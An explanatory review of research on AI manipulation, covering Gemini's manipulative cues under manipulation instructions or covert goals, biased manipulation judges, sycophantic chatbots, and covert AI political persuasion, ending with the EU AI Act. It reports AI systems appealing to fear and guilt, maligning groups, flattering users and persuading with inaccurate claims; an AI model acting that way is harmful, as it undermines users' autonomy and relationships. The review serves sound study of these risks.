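At least one manipulative cue was detected in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the instructions asked for such cues, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an outside group.

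More cues did not consistently mean more influence. Among people whose initial view of a policy opposed Gemini's goal, about 49% changed sides when it had instructions to manipulate and 46% when it had only a covert goal. This difference was not significant. Among people who read cards, 31% changed sides. The manipulation instructions did make a difference in the health experiments, where 55% of such participants changed sides, compared with 41% for the covert goal alone and 46% for the cards.

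Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned a group or raised doubts about people and institutions. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that guilt fails to persuade people.

Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, though their existing views were less likely to become stronger. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had only read cards, and the policies and payments varied by country, so they do not show whether Indians are more or less susceptible to manipulation by AI. Given these differences, researchers still should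 not assume that a result from Britain or America holds in India.

The cue counts also depend on how well the second model judges responses. Its verdicts matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, they matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small additional check on hard cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with ordinary people no better than chance (−0.046).

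The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain it, but the exact percentages are less certain. The judge is weakest on borderline cases, such as the mother's phone call. *CogManip* (2026), which tests 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies, also relies on an AI judge. It acknowledges that identifying covert manipulation is partly subjective and that conversational norms vary between cultures.

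### Where bias could enter

A definition of manipulation can itself favour some people's values. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making someone feel that they have acted wrongly, or would do so by failing to act. They define conformity pressure as pushing someone to follow the norms of another person or a group. If a mother tells her son that a son's place is with his family, her remark fits both definitions. Suppose another mother pushes her son just as hard to stay away, by warning him that he will be miserable at home. Her warning counts as an appeal to fear only if she exaggerates or invents the danger. The definition of an appeal to guilt has no similar condition, so even a deserved reproach counts. A judge that applied these definitions perfectly could therefore flag the mother who believes in duty more often than the one who believes in independence.

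Lists of political persuasion techniques have a similar problem. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels 25 techniques, including appeals to values, patriotism, authority and popularity. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), "flag-waving" includes appeals to strong feelings about a nation, race, gender or political preference. Listing a technique does not necessarily mean condemning it. But a developer who used one of these lists to detect manipulation could flag people who argue from faith or national loyalty more often than people who argue from costs and benefits.

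One safeguard is to separate description from moral judgement. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) does this by making identifying manipulation and judging whether it is wrong two separate parts of its taxonomy. An annotator could then record that the mother appealed to guilt without having to decide whether her son deserved it.

Annotators' values affect how they apply a definition of manipulation, and recruitment can narrow the range of those values. To annotate ReaMent, candidates had to match at least 85% of the labels on 100 film dialogues from MentalManip. This test excludes careless people, but it could also exclude careful people whose idea of manipulation differs from that of the students who labelled MentalManip.

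In the related task of rating toxic language, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Models can learn this kind of bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be called offensive by models trained on widely used labels.

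GPT-4 confused toxic language with manipulation, so a dialect that models wrongly treat as toxic might also lead to more accusations of manipulation. Researchers would have to test this directly, because an insult and a guilt trip are different things, and bias in toxicity labels does not prove that manipulation labels have the same bias.

The identities of the people in a conversation could also affect whether a model judges it manipulative. MentalManip and ReaMent replace speakers' names with "Person1" and "Person2". This removes one source of bias from the labels, but the datasets can't be used to test how a model would respond to the names. Real users usually say who they are talking about. A model could then use a person's identity to guess their intentions, much as DeepSeek used an author's nationality to guess what he ought to believe.

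This risk might be greater for methods that focus on intentions. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve before it gave a verdict. The number of manipulative dialogues it missed fell from 187 to 130, while false flags rose from 96 to 110. Noggle's account supports judging manipulation by intentions, but a model that assumes a mother in Lahore wants obedience and a mother in Oslo is just lonely would carry that assumption into its verdict.

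### Error rates by group

Researchers can calculate the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) separately for each group *g*:

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}} \qquad \text{FNR}_g = \frac{\text{manipulative cases missed}}{\text{all manipulative cases}}$$

Suppose a chatbot judges 1,000 invented calls from mothers in Oslo and 1,000 from mothers in Lahore, and a panel has labelled 200 calls in each group manipulative.

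| | Oslo | Lahore |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative calls caught | 140 | 180 |
| Manipulative calls missed | 60 | 20 |
| Harmless calls flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Harmless calls cleared | 760 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 10% |

The chatbot is equally accurate for both cities, so a developer who reported only accuracy would miss that it makes different mistakes in each. A mother in Lahore is twice as likely as one in Oslo to be falsely accused of manipulation. A son in Oslo whose mother is manipulative is three times as likely as one in Lahore to be told that nothing is wrong.

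Error rates can hide a model's bias if the people who labelled the data share it. If the panel had shared some of the chatbot's prejudice and labelled 40 of those 80 harmless Lahore calls manipulative, the false positive rate for Lahore would have been 40 out of 760, or 5.3%, almost the same as for Oslo. Most of the evidence of bias against these mothers would have disappeared, even though the chatbot's verdicts were the same.

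### The closest direct tests

Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether identity affects judgements of manipulation. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 475 Reddit posts about unhealthy relationships, one for each combination of narrator and partner gender. They asked four models whether the partner intended to exert power and control. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

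| Model | Woman about a man | Man about a woman | Man about a man | Woman about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 20.6% | 16.8% | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 20.3% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 4 | 31.9% | 21.7% | 28.9% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 31.2% | 30.7% | 32.8% | 32.8% |

Grok and GPT labelled the partner's behaviour as intended to control more often when the partner was a man, whatever the narrator's gender. Llama did so only when the narrator was also a man. This broadly fits the finding that models tend to judge men more harshly in quarrels. All four models were also less likely to label a female partner's behaviour emotional abuse, at least when the narrator was a man.

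Prama and colleagues interpret their results as the models' failure to recognise male victims. But they had no expert labels to compare the verdicts with, so the models might instead have been too quick to accuse men. Gemini's results for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten questions. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be an error, so Gemini's figures need particular caution.

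In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) varied the user's language and the partner's stated motive. In their scenario, a woman's boyfriend has pressed her to share her phone's location, and she asks for help writing a letter apologising for having refused. The researchers translated the request into nine languages without mentioning a country and collected 3,528 responses from seven models. They recorded whether each model refused to write the letter and whether it described the boyfriend's behaviour as control.

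GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every language. The other five models refused outright 70% of the time in English, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. Yet when the boyfriend's only stated motive was love, these five described his behaviour as control almost as often in Chinese (60%) as in English (64%). A model can therefore recognise control and still help the user give in to it, and a test that only has models label the behaviour would not detect this.

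The boyfriend's motive had no reliable effect on the label in English. In Hindi, the five models identified control in 83% of responses when he said he wanted to keep her safe, 53% when he acted out of love and 40% when he said that an ex had cheated on him. The protective motive seems to have made the control more obvious rather than disguising it. The effect of a stated motive on the label can therefore depend on the language the user writes in.

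Neither study asked models to label manipulation in general, and neither varied moral, religious or political values. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) varies politics by giving models partisan personas, but it measures which persuasive messages they endorse, not which they label manipulative. It is still unclear how much models' judgements of manipulation depend on the values of the people involved.

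### A test that separates identity from values

Researchers could answer this question with matched pairs by changing the persuader, the target and the values separately. They could start with 200 phone calls, some clearly harmless, some clearly manipulative and some in between. Each call would have eight versions, covering every combination of a mother in Oslo or Lahore, a son or a daughter on the phone, and an appeal to family duty or to independence. Ten verdicts on each version would make 16,000, enough to compare the effect of each change with the random variation in the chatbot's verdicts.

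The appeal to independence, such as "A grown man belongs out in the world", would have to be as forceful as the appeal to duty. People from both moral traditions could rate how forceful each version is, and the researchers could keep only the pairs in which both groups rated the two versions about equally.

The results might look like these invented figures, which show how often the chatbot called the mother manipulative:

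| | Appeal to duty | Appeal to independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Oslo** | 28% | 20% |
| **Lahore** | 34% | 21% |

Moving the mother to Lahore adds 6 percentage points when she appeals to duty but only 1 when she appeals to independence. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

$$(34 - 28) - (21 - 20) = 5$$

The chatbot is harsher on appeals to duty in both cities, but especially in Lahore. Testing location and values separately could miss this combination. A version that did not state the mother's values would show whether the chatbot assumes them from where she lives.

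The test also needs to vary something that may legitimately affect the verdict, such as sincerity on Noggle's account. In one version, the mother could tell her sister that she believes every word, and in another that she is only playing on her son's guilt. If the verdict changes with location but not with sincerity, the chatbot is ignoring good evidence about her intentions and responding to something irrelevant. The researchers should also ask the chatbot for ordinary advice about each call, since Chang and colleagues found that a model's label may not match the help it gives.

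### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Standard datasets combine several people's opinions into one label. Wang, Yang and colleagues published a version of MentalManip based on majority votes and a smaller one containing only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. Yang, Ma and Gao and their colleagues all used the smaller version for their tests. Its labels are more reliable, but it leaves out the 27% of dialogues on which the annotators disagreed. If people's values affect their labels, the effect is most likely to show in those dialogues.

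An alternative is to keep the proportion of people who called a conversation manipulative. If that proportion is *q* and the model gives a probability *p*, a common way to score the model is

$$\text{loss} = -\left[q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when *p* = *q*. If two of three annotators call the mother manipulative, training on this score encourages the model to give a probability of about 67%. Using the majority label instead would set *q* to 1 and train the model to be certain.

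Even a proportion may not show which groups disagree. If 80% of Norwegian annotators and 20% of Pakistani annotators called the mother manipulative, equal numbers from each country would give an average of 50%. That average could also mean that everyone found the case hard to judge. Three students per dialogue are too few to compare groups, so researchers need to recruit enough annotators from each group and record relevant facts about them.

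Some disagreement is error, and giving every opinion equal weight would preserve mistakes made by tired or careless annotators. Weighting votes by confidence to reduce these mistakes could introduce another bias. In MentalManip, the men rated their confidence at 3.96 out of 5 on average and the women at 3.61, so the men's votes would count for slightly more even if they were no more accurate. Having the same people label some conversations twice would be safer. Labels that change at random are probably noise, but if Norwegian and Pakistani annotators each give the same answers again, the disagreement between them is probably real.

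## How biased AI advice affects human decisions

A biased answer changes a person's decision only if they ask a chatbot for advice (exposure), give its answer some weight (trust) and act differently because of it (adoption). For example, a son might ask a chatbot about his mother and ring her less often because of its answer. If many people ask the same chatbot, its bias pushes their decisions in the same direction (repetition). Most experiments have participants use a chatbot, so they don't test whether people would ask one on their own. They also measure opinions or plans a few minutes later instead of what people go on to do.

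Repetition can make a small bias matter. Suppose that 100,000 sons with mothers in Oslo and 100,000 with mothers in Lahore each describe a harmless phone call. The chatbot wrongly calls 5% of the Oslo mothers and 10% of the Lahore mothers manipulative, and a fifth of the sons who hear this see less of their mothers as a result. The numbers of mothers affected in Oslo and Lahore are

$$100{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.2 = 2{,}000$$

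A prejudiced relative could do the same harm in one family, but relatives in other families may have different prejudices. Researchers can estimate the 5% and the 10% by testing the chatbot, but they have to study people to estimate the fifth.

### Recommendations in hiring and careers

Research on how people respond to biased recommendations predates ChatGPT. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, had people read eight short professional biographies and pick the four that belonged to, for example, teachers rather than professors. Some participants also saw a program's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. One program was a neural network, another based its recommendations only on which words a biography contained, and a third chose at random.

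People followed some programs more than others, and accuracy does not explain why. People working alone found 53% of the teachers. The neural network found 86% and the word-based program found 87%. Yet people found 61% when they saw the network's choices and 74% when they saw the word-based program's choices. The screens looked the same and did not identify the program.

Peng and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often people correctly picked women and men. Some programs reduced the bias in people's final decisions, and others increased it. When people followed a program less closely, their decisions were less accurate but less biased. An employer who tests only the program therefore can't tell how biased the resulting hiring decisions will be.

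People can also correct a biased system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching CVs by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and lists became fairer when people deliberated more. But deliberation takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use automatic matching.

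Some people prefer biased advice. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a program suggested college subjects to students based on their interests. One version relied on the choices of people of the same gender. For the other, the researchers removed the direction associated with gender from the program's internal representation of each user, much as Yan, Wu and Le later did with language models. The suggestions became fairer and no less accurate, but the more than 200 students in the study preferred the biased version on average.

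Whether the students accepted a suggested career was related to how male or female they thought it was. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that removing bias from a program is not enough if its users share the bias. The same could be true of the advice on pay that Born and colleagues studied. If a chatbot steers a woman towards remote work instead of company shares, she may find the suggestion sensible because she has heard similar advice all her life.

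### Advice on personal conflicts

These programs made short recommendations, whereas a chatbot can discuss a user's problem at length. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot sides with the user. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about blame. The forum's voters had judged the narrator of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of these narrators that they were not at fault.

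The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's judgement that they were wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The researchers checked that the sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

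Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how sycophancy affected these ratings.

| Rating | Hypothetical conflict | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| In the right | +2.04 (up 62%) | +1.04 (up 25%) |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 (down 28%) | −0.49 (down 10%) |

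The paper's text gives the live-chat coefficient for repair as 0.49, but it should be −0.49. The confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22, and the chart also shows a fall.

The live chats are the better guide to ordinary use because people were discussing their own conflicts and could compare the chatbot's opinion with their own memories. This may be one reason the effect was smaller in the live chats. Both experiments measured only intentions, and a person who feels less inclined to apologise that day may still apologise a week later.

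The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the results. Participants still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so their trust was a poor safeguard against one-sided advice.

The measured effect of flattery also depends on what it is compared with. In the hypothetical experiment, the other reply told people they were wrong, so the 28% gap combines any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view. In one experiment, in which 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants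 blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

The two findings are compatible, because someone can become surer that he was right, and less inclined to apologise, without thinking worse of his mother. But the second finding makes it harder to argue that one flattering conversation turns people against their families.

Neither team tested whether chatbots flatter some groups more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that controlling for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect. So if a chatbot sided with daughters more readily than with sons, daughters would probably end up less willing to make peace, even if they were no more easily influenced than sons.

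### Effects over days and weeks

People who use chatbots for personal advice often return to them. In the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot. Participants normally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

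Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, versus 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people. After most conversations, they reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

A separate experiment with 592 people helps explain how this could affect decisions. After one sycophantic conversation, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation, and were more likely to feel that they had already discussed it enough. Both effects were small, but they could matter if the son no longer feels like calling his sister, who might have told him that their mother says the same things to everyone.

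In a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind, personalisation had less influence than repeated use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about the user from earlier sessions, another had summaries of previous conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

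Users of all three versions came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up most of these changes. After the first day, users of the personalised versions were less inclined to take the advice than users of the plain version. The version with summaries had nothing to remember yet, so its users cannot have been reacting to being remembered. Its instructions on how to personalise answers may have put them off.

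A few results suggested that chatbots had more influence on people they remembered. In a task at the end of the week, these people accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the changes over the week could have come from participants getting used to the study.

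Personalisation therefore seems more likely to affect what a chatbot tells a user than how readily the user follows its advice. A stored profile gives a model more information about a user's age, income or religion, and so more opportunities to treat that user differently. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues did not test whether the advice itself was worse for some groups.

### Influence on political views

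Researchers have studied AI's influence on political opinions in more detail than its influence on personal decisions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the positions of 43 models and then tested whether talking to a model moves people towards its position. On questions from a large American voter survey, all the models were on the Democratic side overall, though individual models could be conservative on particular issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

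In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They gave their opinion on some proposals immediately, but for most they first talked to a model for three minutes. The researchers chose models with strongly liberal or conservative positions on the topic. They instructed some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

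The models with instructions moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards their side than the others did. The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The average effect of 3.5 points that the paper reports across all the models is due to the models with instructions.

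Users therefore do not automatically adopt a model's political lean. The naturally behaving models may have had little effect because they expressed few opinions. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five other models, a panel of AI judges classed 64% to 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Three minutes is also a short time, and the main analysis included 391 chats in which the participant never typed anything.

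#### What models can do when they try

Models are very persuasive when instructed to be. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

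The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this advantage. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, as their suspicions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of false claims.

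Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour, which few of these studies did. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about the charity Save the Children gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked about something unrelated. People who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months. But a decision can have consequences long after the opinion behind it has faded. For example, a woman who asks for a lower salary on a chatbot's advice may earn less for years, even if she forgets the conversation.

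#### What happens in ordinary use

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

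The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points can't be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, which use a scale of 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate.

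Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power found in these studies has not appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. The field experiment is stronger evidence than this lack of visible persuasion, because a successful covert campaign might be hard to notice.

Together, the experiments suggest that lack of exposure is the main obstacle to political influence. Models can change people's minds in a focused conversation about politics, but people seldom have one unless someone arranges it. This obstacle offers less protection when people seek personal advice. A son who describes a problem with his mother at length and asks for a verdict has started the kind of focused conversation that covert political chatbots seldom have with users, and he may have no settled view to defend.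 A job seeker who asks what salary to request is in a similar position.

### Trust and warnings

People seem to argue less with a chatbot than with a person. In *From People to Prompts*, an interview about his research, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people debated matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

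Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in persuading a machine because they assume that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed. If he is right, a user could accept a biased verdict without trusting the chatbot much. He and his colleagues initially wanted to know whether people take on AI's biases, but these experiments tested only whether people adopt an AI's opinions.

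Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can make them resist its attempts to persuade them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) selected 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that a trade deficit makes a country poorer. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

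Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

This shows that people can discount advice from a chatbot they believe is biased against them, but it does not show that they discount the advice that deserves it. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less likely to correct their mistakes. Politicians could use such warnings to discredit accurate answers as easily as slanted ones.

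How much a disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence depends on what it says. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues. A simple label had a small effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Bias in ordinary advice is harder to disclose because there is no intent to persuade that a notice could reveal. A company would have to measure the bias and then describe it in terms users could apply to their own case, such as "this chatbot tends to judge men more harshly in quarrels".

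### What a wrong manipulation label could do

None of these experiments had a chatbot tell people that someone close to them was manipulative, so any claim about how a wrong label affects a relationship is an inference.

A chatbot that tells a man "your mother is manipulating you" makes a stronger claim than one that says "you did nothing wrong". The claim concerns her character or intentions as well as his conduct, and it can change how he interprets what she does next. If she cries, apologises or says she misses him, he may see another tactic. She then has almost no way to prove the chatbot wrong, and may not even know he asked it.

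Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such a verdict would make the son less willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding on blame is a reason to doubt that a single conversation would do lasting damage. However, both teams tested replies that supported the user. An accusation against the other person could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the son, who has known his mother all his life, dismisses it.

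Missing real manipulation could do more harm than making a false accusation. If a partner really is controlling, a chatbot that calls his behaviour loving may persuade the user to put up with it. A developer might reasonably accept some false accusations to miss fewer dangerous cases. But if most of those accusations fall on mothers from one country, or on men, that group suffers most of the harm from a policy meant to protect everyone.

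The effect might also depend on whether the chatbot writes "She appealed to your sense of guilt" or "She is manipulative". An experiment could test this by showing people one of these sentences after they describe a real conflict, then asking a few weeks later how often they have been in touch with the other person.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of manipulation. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

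- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to them or to somebody else.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The Act's introductory text lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those whose social or economic situation can make them vulnerable. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide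 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The threshold of significant harm excludes many cases of manipulation. A chatbot that manipulates someone into buying a slightly worse toaster would probably not meet it, but one that talks a confused pensioner out of her savings could. The company does not have to intend the harm, because the law covers effects as well as aims.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding on courts, place lawful persuasion outside the ban. They describe persuasion as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy, and allow it to appeal to emotions as well as reason if people get accurate information and remain free to weigh it up. Susser and colleagues define persuasion more narrowly, as working only through reasons. Under the guidelines, an openly persuasive chatbot like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment could be lawful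 if its claims were accurate. A covert one is closer to what the ban describes, but significant harm would be hard to prove from an effect of one percentage point on opinions about an economic policy.

These rules concern manipulation by an AI system, so they do not directly cover a chatbot that wrongly accuses a person of it. Telling the son that his mother is manipulative may cause him to make a decision he would not otherwise have made. The law also counts harm to other people, so her distress could be relevant if it were serious enough. But it is hard to describe an honest mistake, openly stated, as a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The case would be different if a company designed a chatbot to turn users against their families so that the users would spend more time with it.

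The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't fill this gap. A chatbot that misjudges mothers in Lahore twice as often as mothers in Oslo treats them unequally, but it doesn't exploit any weakness of the sons who ask about them. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out gender and moral or political values. The Act has stricter requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but family advice is not one of these uses. The requirements therefore don't oblige a company to check whether its chatbot labels some groups manipulative more often than others.
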